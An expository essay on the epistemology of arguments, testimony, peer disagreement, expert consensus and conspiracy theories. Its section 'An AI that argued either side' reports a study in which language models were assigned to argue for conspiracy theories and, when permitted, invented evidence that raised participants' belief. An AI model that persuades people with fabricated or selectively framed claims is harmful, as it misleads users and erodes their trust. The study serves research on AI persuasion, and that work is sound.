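The illustrative figures favour Fantl here. After finding no flaw, the amateur is 98.5% sure that the argument is misleading, and experts catch 98% of misleading arguments. She should therefore be about 97% sure that an expert would find the flaw in this one, assuming that what fools her is no more likely than usual to fool an expert. So she has little reason to imitate a stumped expert unless she hears that a real expert was stumped. The figures also allow a weak version of Ballantyne's point, since finding no flaw should raise her confidence that the argument is not misleading from 1% to 1.5%.

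Ballantyne's better objection concerns where the 1% came from. Fantl allows that a claim can strike you as obviously false, and that this can sometimes amount to knowledge. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of the obvious hasn't been trained on a representative sample of the facts. Fantl answers that you don't need to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that amateurs often have much better support than a feeling, as when they know that chlorophyll makes plants green.

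Ballantyne seems to be right about specialised subjects. If the amateur's evidence justified a starting point of 20%, the same argument would take her to about 27%, and she never had knowledge in the first place. How far an amateur should be moved by an argument she cannot answer depends much more on whether her evidence justifies her prior than on the argument.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

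Some arguments may deserve even less weight than a ratio of 1.5 would give them. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend meant the skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander came to think that most people are better off without that skill.

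When he was young he read books of pseudohistory by writers such as Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world. Velikovsky convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other writers of the same kind, who were nearly as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. At most one of them could be right, so in this field he could not judge a theory by how convincing he found it.

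Alexander argues on Bayesian grounds that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he should keep his prior. He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychological term for giving up after repeated failure. He applies it only to fields where he knows little and misleading arguments are notorious. He did not apply it to ivermectin, because he is a doctor and could read the trials himself.

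The policy also leads people to ignore true arguments. An amateur who followed it from the 1920s would have ignored Alfred Wegener's argument for continental drift until geologists accepted in the 1960s that the continents move. For most amateurs, the delay would have done no harm.

### Hume on miracles

David Hume compared the same two improbabilities in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), when he discussed testimony about miracles. He defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Because uniform experience supports those laws, Hume thought it was as strong as any evidence from experience could be against a miracle. In Bayesian terms, a miracle has a tiny prior probability. He concluded that he would believe a witness to a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event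 to have happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds of some miracle are one in a billion. A careful witness would report it 99% of the time if it had happened, and would wrongly report it once in 10,000 times if it hadn't. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which raises the odds to only about 1 in 100,000. You can be nearly certain that her report is wrong without knowing what went wrong. An argument you can't fault is like her report, except that arguments mislead amateurs far more often than once in 10,000 times.

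A claim with a tiny prior can still be believable, however. Victor Reppert compares miracles with lotteries. Anybody's chance of winning is very small, but we believe the report that names the winner, because she would be about as unlikely to be named if she hadn't won. Suppose there are ten million tickets and the newspaper names the wrong winner 1% of the time. The chance that it would name this woman by mistake is one in a billion, so the report has a likelihood ratio of about a billion, and you can be 99% sure that she won. Reppert says miracles differ because people often report them falsely, including people who are otherwise credible.

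The lottery also helps clarify what Hume's rule means. On one reading listed in *Hume, Miracles, and Probabilities*, a set of lecture slides, testimony makes a miracle more likely than not only if the miracle's prior probability exceeds the probability, given the testimony, that it didn't happen. The lottery winner's claim fails that test, since one in ten million is less than 1%, yet we are right to believe her. On another reading, the miracle must be more probable than its absence, given the testimony. That is trivially true, but it shows which two probabilities to compare.

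In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, John Earman finds that probability theory clarifies Hume's argument but does not support his stronger claims, such as that no testimony can make a miracle credible. Three witnesses like the careful one above would bring the odds to about 970 to 1 in the miracle's favour if they were independent. But people who think they have seen a miracle tend to talk to each other about it, so their reports may not be independent.

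Hume may not have needed the stronger claim. Keith Parsons notes that Hume thought testimony might establish an event contrary to the usual course of nature, and denied only that it could prove a miracle well enough to found a religion. Millican (2025) writes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that the argument's meaning and merits are both still highly controversial.

### Good's theorem

All this concerns what to conclude from an argument after reading it. I. J. Good's theorem, which Beddor used against people who would hire an epistemic bodyguard, bears on whether to read it at all. Suppose you must choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on, and you could first make a free observation whose possible results are E₁, E₂ and so on. Write EU for expected utility, the average value of an act weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes. Then

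Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

On the left, you look first and then take the best act given what you saw. On the right, you pick one act now and stick to it whatever you would have seen. Looking first can't be worse on average, because after looking you can still do what you would have done anyway.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner of the theorem in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. In one of her examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when he can work only if the weather is fine. Suppose he gains £100 if he goes and it is fine, loses £80 if he goes and it rains, and gets nothing if he stays at home. He thinks fine weather is 60% likely, so going is worth £28 on average.

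Now he can get a free forecast that is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be. He will go if it predicts sun and stay at home if it predicts rain, a plan worth £50.80. A forecast that was right only 55% of the time would neither help nor harm him, since he should go whatever it predicted.

Good's result depends on the forecast being free. The photographer should pay at most £22.80 for the good forecast and nothing for the poor one. Reading an argument takes time, and the amateur who started at 1% will end up at either 1.5% or 0.25%. If she would act the same way at both, reading it has no value in Good's terms, unless she enjoys it.

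The theorem also requires the photographer to take account of everything he learns, including how the forecast reached him. Suppose it comes from a rival who wants the town to herself and who looks through forecasts until she finds one that predicts rain. If he treats it like any other 90% forecast, he will stay at home and lose an expected £28. If he knows how she chose it, he will realise that she would have brought him a forecast of rain whatever the weather, and he will ignore it and go. Salow similarly says that if someone picks out a newspaper because it contradicts the one you read, you can read it and reasonably keep your belief.

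He must also respond to the forecast correctly. If he takes the 55% forecast too seriously and stays at home whenever it predicts rain, his expected gain falls from £28 to £18.60, and he would be better off without the forecast, like Beddor's man who gave up BuzzFeed.

Philosophers have found stranger exceptions to Good's theorem, though these don't arise with hoax videos. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first look up the novel's villain, but rationally declines because knowing would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false as a general rule, and that the sound advice is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question, which you can usually do by looking first.

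### An AI that argued either side

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to good and bad cases made with equal skill. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against believing it, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75.

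Each participant then discussed the theory by text with a large language model, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in each of the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth. Participants rated the theory again immediately afterwards. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

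The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was allowed to make up evidence. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points, from about 55, when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour after the model presented a string of invented evidence.

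Participants showed little sign of noticing the false claims. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims made in support of the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, versus 3.8) and said they had learned more new information from them.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0. False claims on the conspiracy side fell to 5.9%. Some of the change occurred because the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed in about one conversation in seven, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model did, or would have done, as it was told, the advantage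 of the true side shrank to about 3 points and was barely significant. A model can mislead without lying by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the hoax videos show only selected seconds of film.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each used one of four newer models, which were again allowed to make things up. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The models differ in other ways, so this is a loose comparison, but the effect on belief plainly didn't shrink in proportion to the share of false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

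For these participants, then, being persuaded by a conversation was close to worthless as evidence that the argument was right, much as Alexander found with pseudohistory. A very large change was slightly better evidence. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, and 7% did when it argued in favour. Since the theories were nearly always false, shifts of that size were about 2.3 times as common when the model was arguing for the truth. That ratio may overstate how well large shifts tracked the truth, because someone who starts at 55 has more room to fall than to rise.

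These results don't show that people can't reason. Costello and colleagues think that participants responded to apparent facts, which nobody can check mid-conversation. Responding to facts is sensible, and when only real facts were allowed, the false side became about two-thirds less persuasive. So the experiments mostly tested whether people can spot an invented fact, and are weaker evidence about whether they can spot a bad inference from facts they know to be true.

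Each participant had also heard only one side. After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers disclosed that the model might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it began. The result seems to favour rebuttal, but it doesn't isolate how well participants judged the arguments, because learning that someone may have lied to you is a reason to discount what they told you, however good the rebuttal is.

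People were also more careful about what they would pass on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly post in favour of the theory dropped by 24 percentage points after the model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the model argued for it, and the rise was not statistically significant for any of the models.

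None of the participants had strong reason to reject the theory they discussed. They started near the middle of the scale, where an argument of any given strength moves people furthest. Going from 55 to 68.6 takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Somebody who started at 1% and gave the conversation the same weight would finish at about 1.8%. Costello and colleagues leave open whether confirmed sceptics would be that hard to move.

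## Disagreement with fringe views and the weight of expert consensus

An argument for a fringe view usually reaches you through someone who believes it. The friend who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings is sensible in most respects, and he may have spent more time on the subject than you have. His disagreement with you is evidence too, separate from his arguments. Philosophers who ask how much such evidence should change your confidence usually start with a much smaller disagreement over a restaurant bill.

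### Two answers to the same sum

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines that you and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split it evenly. You and one of your friends each work out the shares in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers have differed, each of you has been right about half the time. Neither of you is sleepier or drunker than the other tonight.

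Christensen thinks you should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely, and nearly everyone agrees that you should at least be much less sure of $43. The friend is your epistemic peer, which Adam Elga defines as someone you think is as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagree. Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer should move you substantially towards the peer's opinion, on controversial subjects as well as on sums. The steadfast view is that you can often keep your belief.

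Kelly (2006) defended a strong form of the steadfast view. Suppose you and a peer study the same evidence and, as far as you can tell, she draws the wrong conclusion from it. Kelly argued that how well she handled the evidence is relevant to whether you should trust her about it, and so can break the tie between you. You needn't think she is a worse judge in general, since equally skilled chess players don't always draw. For Kelly, which of you can reasonably stand firm typically depends on which of you has actually read the evidence correctly.

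Christensen replies that you should ask, before the bill arrives, which of you is more likely to have made a mistake if you disagree about it. You would say that you were both equally likely to be wrong, even though you know that your own reasoning would seem convincing at the time. Finding it convincing once you do disagree is therefore no reason to change your answer. Similarly, if your watch shows 4:10 and your friend's identical watch shows 4:20, the fact that you are wearing one of them doesn't make it more likely to be right.

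This reply rests on a principle called Independence. As Christensen states it in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, when you are deciding whether to revise your belief about a claim in light of someone else's, it requires you to assess how far to trust their belief without relying on the reasoning behind your own. Without some such rule, a layman could dismiss an entire profession on the ground that the claim is true and so the experts must all be wrong.

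Kelly later softened his position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) holds that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the disagreement. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim, and you read it correctly, but your peer misreads it and arrives at 80%. If you both average the two figures, you both end up at 50%, and the original evidence no longer makes any difference. Kelly thinks you should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%.

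Christensen answers that splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement, which is one piece of evidence, and that nobody has to call the resulting belief reasonable overall. The peer who misread the evidence still has every reason to reread it properly. Christensen adds that steadfast philosophers also need something like Independence. If two people split a bill of $71.20 with a 20% tip and round up, each owes $43, and no fact about a friend can make that arithmetic less conclusive. If you gave the arithmetic its full weight, you could ignore a crowd of expert calculators who all said you had made a mistake. So anyone who thinks a friend's answer of $45 should worry you at all must set the arithmetic partly aside. *More Hope for Conciliationism* supports him, arguing that the conciliatory view probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect ordinary beliefs at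 all.

Good philosophers disagree about conciliationism, which ought to make a conciliationist less confident in it. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is slightly more confident in it than he should be by its own standard.

### A share larger than the whole bill

Now suppose the friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Hardly anyone thinks you should take this seriously. The natural reason is that a share can't be bigger than the bill, but this looks like your own reasoning about the disputed sum, which you can't use under Independence. Can the absurdity of an answer still count against the person who gives it?

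Christensen thinks you can trust your answer over your friend's because of the kind of reasoning that supports it, without relying on the reasoning itself. Comparing a share with the total is much harder to get wrong than mental arithmetic, and you have no sign that your friend did it. Elga appeals to your judgment before the bill came. You would have said then that if your friend gave an answer that struck you as insane, she would probably be the one in error. Kelly has the simplest explanation, which is that you know the total and it rules out a $450 share, whoever suggests it.

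On Kelly's account, a strong enough case against a claim is all you need to reject it. An example from Christensen suggests that being very sure is not enough. Your friend holds one ticket in a lottery of a million. Each ticket has three numbers, and their sum is its entry in the draw. You add hers up in your head and see that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, so you are more than 99.9999% sure that she lost. If she then adds them up and says, without joking, that she won, your confidence should collapse.

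Suppose, for example, that each of you gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to come out as any of a million totals. The chance that she won and you added wrongly is about one in 100 million. The chance that she lost and mistakenly got exactly the winning total is also about one in 100 million. So after hearing her answer you should think it about as likely as not that she won, even though your prior was a million to one against. A mental slip could easily produce $450 through a misplaced decimal point, but it would hardly ever produce the winning number. The weight an answer deserves depends on how easily someone could come to give it if it were false.

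How much weight to give a fringe view depends partly on how people come to hold it. People can come to believe that NASA faked the moon landings in many ways that have nothing to do with whether it did, such as watching a well-edited video or trusting a brother-in-law, so their belief is weak evidence. Christensen makes a similar point about a friend who believes she is the messiah, and about a parent who rates her own child above every other young violinist at his school. You can discount both beliefs without examining the case for either, because you know how people tend to acquire them.

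Something may also have gone badly wrong with one of you. Christensen imagines that you worked out the $43 on paper, checked it several times and confirmed it on a calculator, and that your friend says she did the same and got $45 every time. Two careful people would almost never disagree after all that checking, so perhaps one of them is lying, joking or having a psychotic episode. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself, since you know that you aren't joking, but not for her. So you may keep your answer, and you could have worked out that you should before seeing the bill.

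This reasoning does not carry over well to the Moon landings. It works for simple sums because people who have checked them repeatedly almost never disagree, so a disagreement is a sign of something bizarre. Disagreement about the landings isn't bizarre. Most of the 6% of Americans who called them a hoax in the Gallup poll were presumably sober and meant it, so the friend at dinner is probably sincere and sane, but mistaken.

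### Someone who disagrees with you about everything

Fringe beliefs often come in groups, and Christensen has a model of what repeated disagreement shows. In it, everyone owns a different almanac. Of these almanacs, 99% are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, made by Acme, are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to be sure that yours isn't an Acme. You look up a fact, and a stranger's almanac gives a different answer.

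On these figures, if the entries are simple yes-or-no answers, the disagreement should cut your confidence in your own almanac's entry from 98% to about 60%. The chance that the stranger has an Acme rises from 1% to 20%. If a second, unrelated entry also conflicts, that chance rises to 86%, and a third conflict raises it above 99%, so you can go back to trusting your own almanac on all three. Christensen uses 17 conflicts, but three are enough. So if a man disagrees with you about the Moon landings, the shape of the Earth and the safety of tap water, you need not become partly agnostic about each of them. The disagreements have to be fairly independent, so if someone rejects three claims because he distrusts one government agency, they count as a single disagreement.

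The model also requires you to be confident that you aren't the one with the Acme. Christensen raises this difficulty himself, with the example of a man in an aluminium foil hat who says that nearly everybody is deluded. The man says he learned this from Elvis, whose image he saw in his waffle that morning. You were relying on your own mind being in order, but he disputes that. If you must set aside everything he disputes, you have no grounds left for discounting his view, and Independence seems to require you to take him seriously.

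The reply is that Independence only tells you how to assess the other person, so it has to be combined with a rule about when to change your mind. Under one possible rule, you must revise unless your independent assessment gives you good reason to think you are more likely to be right. This leads to scepticism, since nobody has neutral grounds against a person who disputes everything. Christensen prefers a rule on which you must revise only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as likely to be right as you are. You have no such reason in the case of the man in the foil hat.

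Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends the same rule and concludes that the more you disagree with someone, the less common ground you have for judging that person your peer, and so the less the disagreement should trouble you. Suppose you think abortion is permissible. Ann disagrees but shares your other moral views, Beth disagrees with you on most moral and political questions, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you on every moral question. Ann's disagreement should worry you most and Clarisse's least. Vavova applies the same reasoning to someone who expects the world to end tomorrow because a clairvoyant tapped her crystal ball with a toad's foot.

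Nathan King objects that if you have no idea whether a dissenter is as reliable as you are, that should itself make you less sure. Vavova answers that this reasoning would undermine all your beliefs at once, so it raises the old problem of scepticism, which has little to do with whether anyone actually disagrees with you.

The rule is still awkward because it requires least of the people who disagree most, including the man in the foil hat. Once he sets aside everything he and the scientists dispute, he will find no good reason to regard them as his equals. Conciliationists can fairly reply that his beliefs are unreasonable on other grounds, since responding correctly to disagreement does not make a badly formed belief reasonable. But then we need those other grounds to explain what is wrong with his beliefs. Elga's treatment of Ann and Beth, two imagined friends at opposite ends of politics,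 raises a similar concern. He argues that Ann need not count Beth as a peer on abortion, because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about so many related questions. Christensen doubts this, since Ann may well know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

Many believers in fringe views are certain of them, which is a problem if conciliation means averaging. If you put the probability of the hoax at 1% and your friend puts it at 100%, the average is a little over 50%. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, finds that existing conciliatory rules go wrong when the other person is sure or almost sure, and proposes a Bayesian rule instead. In Bayesian terms, your friend's certainty is evidence, and its likelihood ratio determines how much it should move you. If hoax believers would be just as certain whether or not there had been a hoax, the ratio is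 1 and his certainty should not change your view.

None of this fully settles the case of the friend at dinner. He isn't wearing foil, and he agrees with you about nearly everything except the Moon, so he is much more like Ann than like Clarisse. You have plenty of independent evidence that he is bright and honest, but the number and quality of the people on the other side outweigh him. Vavova notes that if 70 of your peers agree with you and 30 don't, you can reasonably stay more confident than if they were evenly split. Nearly everyone with relevant expertise disagrees with your friend about the Moon landings, and they are better placed to judge than either of you. He may say that they are lying or all repeating one another, so you need some way to judge whether they are.

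### How a non-expert can judge experts

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can reasonably choose between two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. The novice could try to settle the issue herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over her. We have already seen how little it means when an amateur can find no flaw in an argument. Goldman has her assess the experts instead, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

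- the arguments that each of them gives
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what qualified people think of the two experts, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

The arguments are of some use even to someone who can't follow them. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only a specialist can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can check. "This basalt formed in the absence of water" is esoteric, while "The flag is still moving ten seconds after he lets go" is exoteric. An eclipse forecast becomes exoteric once the date arrives, which is why track records can help a novice.

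A novice can also watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers the rebuttals, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether any of the rebuttals is sound. Goldman treats this as an indication, not proof, and trusts signs such as quickness and fluency much less, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can fake them. Hoax videos are a good reason for caution, since their makers can list many points that nobody in the video answers.

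### What a consensus is worth

Counting how many people hold a view can mislead, as Goldman shows with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru says that the world is ending and 10,000 followers agree, their agreement gives a novice no more evidence than the guru's word alone.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

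[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | ¬H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, ¬H)]

The left-hand factor is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand factor is the weight Y's agreement adds. If Y is a blind follower, he will agree with X whether H is true or false, so his factor is 1 and he adds nothing. Goldman points out that Y needn't always follow X for this to hold. If Y follows X only 40% of the time, he still adds nothing, so long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

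Suppose each expert would believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so that one expert's belief multiplies the odds of the claim by 4. Ten experts who came to believe it independently multiply the odds by about a million, but only by 4 if they all copied the same person. Real experts are usually somewhere in between. For example, suppose X believes the claim, and Y checks X's work and endorses it. If Y would endorse it 95% of the time when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by another 1.9. Starting from even odds, X's belief alone raises the probability to 80%, and the two together raise it to about 88%.

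Kelly draws the same conclusion from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Dozens of opinions formed this way may be little better evidence than the opinions of a few teachers. In an earlier, more extreme example of Kelly's, a tyrant kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. All the surviving experts then agree, but nobody has learned anything about who was right.

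David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail when people choose their guru carefully, because each person's choice is then evidence that he is reliable, and even his thousandth follower adds some. This exception matters in ordinary life, since most of us choose doctors and newspapers that way, but it doesn't apply to a group whose members joined for other reasons.

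Agreement among experts is worth most when each of them could have discovered a mistake and would have gained by announcing it. If the Apollo rocks were fakes, a geologist with a sample in her own laboratory would have had a chance to notice, whatever NASA's geologists said, and exposing the fraud would have made her famous. Most websites that make the argument about the waving flag only copied it, so they had no chance to find a mistake. Goldman applies this to creationists. Even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, someone who knew how each group forms its beliefs would not have to side with the larger group.

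### Whether to distrust conspiracy theories as a class

The friend can reply that the geologists are involved in the cover-up. His theory is then a conspiracy theory in the full sense, and philosophers disagree about whether that alone is a reason to reject it. Generalists think conspiracy theories as a class deserve distrust, even before anyone looks at the details, while particularists think each theory has to be judged on its own evidence.

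Neil Levy defends generalism, arguing that we should presume a conspiracy theory unwarranted when it contradicts the account given by the relevant authorities. By authorities he means a wide network of investigators, including scientists, engineers, academics and journalists, who test one another's claims in public. This testing makes their consensus valuable, and an outsider who contradicts it has usually done much less checking. Particularists reply that the presumption depends on whether the network is working properly. In the Moscow trials of the 1930s, Soviet courts convicted old revolutionaries of plotting with Trotsky, and those who called the trials a frame-up were right. Levy can accept this, because Stalin's courts were not part of any network that people could freely criticise. But then someone has to find out whether the network is working properly before applying the presumption,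 and that is already a good part of investigating the particular case.

M. Giulia Napolitano and Quassim Cassam define conspiracy theories as defective. For Napolitano, a conspiracy theory is a belief in a conspiracy that the believer has insulated from counterevidence by treating all such evidence as the conspirators' work. Such a believer gives all counterevidence a likelihood ratio of about 1, so nothing can lower their confidence. Cassam reserves the capitalized term "Conspiracy Theory" for speculative, amateurish theories that serve as political propaganda. M R. X. Dentith, a leading particularist, defines a conspiracy theory simply as any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a main cause. Particularists object that Napolitano and Cassam make generalism true by definition. We would still have to examine a given theory, and how people defend it, to find out whether it is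 insulated or amateurish.

The best argument for particularism is that conspiracies happen. In 1972 men working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex, and his staff conspired to cover it up. Anyone who suspected this at the time had a conspiracy theory in Dentith's sense, and it was true. Generalists can answer that conspiracy theories may deserve distrust as a class even though some are true, just as emails promising an inheritance deserve distrust even though people sometimes inherit money from strangers. They can add that reporters, a Senate committee and the courts established that the Watergate conspiracy happened, and that these are the kind of authorities Levy has in mind.

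Brian Keeley is between the two camps. Like the particularists, he finds no feature that distinguishes bad conspiracy theories from good ones in advance. But he argues that some theories become less credible with age. Each year that nobody confesses and no document leaks, the believer has to add more people to the plot or suppose that they are better at hiding it. To keep believing in the Moon hoax, the friend has had to add geologists and the astronomers at Apache Point. Eventually he must distrust almost every source of public knowledge, including the ones he relies on for everything else. Lee Basham objects that this argument assumes what is in dispute, that our institutions are mostly trustworthy and would expose a large conspiracy. If they are good at hiding things, their silence is only weak evidence that there is no conspiracy.

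Basham's objection has some force against theories about a single secretive agency, where few outsiders could have noticed anything. It has very little force against the claim that the Moon landings were faked, because many people in rival countries and institutions had the means and motive to expose a hoax.

Generalists and particularists about conspiracy theories are closer than their labels suggest. Someone can assign a low prior to the whole class and still examine the evidence for any member of it. If one conspiracy theory in a thousand were true, evidence 20,000 times more likely if a particular theory were true than if it were false, such as a taped confession, would still make that theory about 95% likely. The generalist needs good reason to set the prior that low. The right prior depends on which theories we include and how many of them turned out to be true, and there is no agreed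 count.

### Continental drift and the missing denominator

People who defend fringe views often mention the ones that turned out to be right. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the fit of the coastlines and to matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, including nearly all American ones. In the 1960s, magnetic measurements of the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming along underwater ridges and spreading outwards, and geologists changed their minds within a few years.

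The rejection of Wegener's theory of continental drift shows that a scientific consensus can be wrong for half a century. To judge what that implies for the next fringe view, we would need to know how many such views experts have rejected. Suppose that historians can name 20 that were later accepted. If experts had rejected 100 in all, a fringe view would have a 20% chance of being right, and we should take every one seriously. If they had rejected 20,000, the chance would be one in a thousand. We can't tell which is true from the list of 20 alone. People write books about Wegener, and almost nobody remembers the failed theories, so the list will always seem more impressive than it is.

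Rejection by experts is not in itself evidence for a view, although the line "they laughed at Wegener" can make it sound that way. If experts reject 5% of the true ideas that outsiders bring them and 95% of the false ones, rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 19, which lowers the probability of an idea you thought 50% likely to be true to 5%.

Wegener's critics had reasons to reject continental drift. The forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent, and he thought Greenland was moving by metres a year when the true figure is a few centimetres. But his evidence from fossils and rocks was good, and a geologist in 1930 could reasonably have considered drift much more plausible than the average fringe view. Her reason would have been that evidence, not that other outcasts had been right before.

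Even people who are right may have to become less confident when experts reject their view. Kelly imagines a mathematician who, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She then shows it to several colleagues, who each independently declare it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though her colleagues are wrong, because she knows that people sometimes make mistakes in proofs without noticing. A crank whose proof is flawed feels just as certain and gets the same reply from experts.

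## When facts about the speaker bear on the argument

Kelly's mathematician should listen to her colleagues because they are good at checking proofs, which is a fact about them and not about her proof. Logic textbooks warn students against judging an argument by the person who gives it, but that warning is right for only some uses of facts about people.

### Ad hominem, the genetic fallacy and Bulverism

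Suppose you tell the friend at dinner that he failed physics, so he must be wrong about the flag. This is an ad hominem argument, which rejects what someone says because of who is saying it. His grades have no bearing on whether a flag can keep swinging without air. His argument would have the same flaw if a physicist made it.

Suppose instead you tell him that his idea is false because he got it from a television show. This is the genetic fallacy, which rejects a claim because of where the belief in it came from. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who assumes that a senator's reasons must be bad because the idea came to her in a dream.

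Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that finding out a belief has an unreliable source may show that it is unjustified, but not that it is false. If you learn that your friend got his belief from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, then his belief is no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and you should go back to your prior. His belief would be evidence against the claim only if its source were wrong more often than chance, like a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Klement thinks such sources are rare.

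Bulverism is explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. The writer C. S. Lewis named it in the 1940s after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man. The boy concluded that nobody needs to refute anything.

You would be doing the same if you told the friend that he believes in the hoax because it makes him feel cleverer than other people. That may be true, but it explains an error you haven't yet shown he made. Lewis compares this to wondering whether a man who says he has a large bank balance is engaged in wishful thinking. You can find out only by doing the sum. If he added wrongly, his wishes may then help explain why. The friend can also use this kind of explanation against you, by saying that you believe in the landings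 because you can't bear to think that governments lie.

People rarely commit the crude form of the ad hominem fallacy, according to *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006). In 1970 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the House of Commons that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, said it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau answered that it wouldn't have to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. He was hinting that Hees drank, not arguing that Hees was therefore wrong about the plane. The paper classes the joke as a diversion, which isn't reasoning and so can't be a mistake in reasoning.

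That seems right about Trudeau. But listeners can draw a bad inference that a speaker only hints at, though experiments would have to show how often they do. The joke also spared Trudeau from admitting that Hees had a point, so it was a dismissal whether or not it was a fallacy.

Some personal attacks are relevant. When the actress Brigitte Bardot campaigned against Canada's seal hunt in 2006, an official of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper that French courts had convicted her at least four times of inciting hatred, and asked whether she was fit to teach compassion. Press reports had carried her appeal mainly because she was famous, and they included no arguments from her. Since she was relying on her own standing, her critics could question it. Another reader then hinted in a letter that the official was protecting his industry's profits. Neither letter could show whether the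 hunt was wrong, but both helped readers judge how far to trust the people speaking.

### When an argument screens off its author

You have to judge the speaker when all you have is the speaker's word. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes each making a surprising claim about rocks. A listener, Arthur, reasonably thinks the geologist is 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%. Both then give equally good, full technical arguments, with references that Arthur looks up and finds correct. If he can follow the technical details, he should now think the geologist is at most slightly more likely than the boy to be right.

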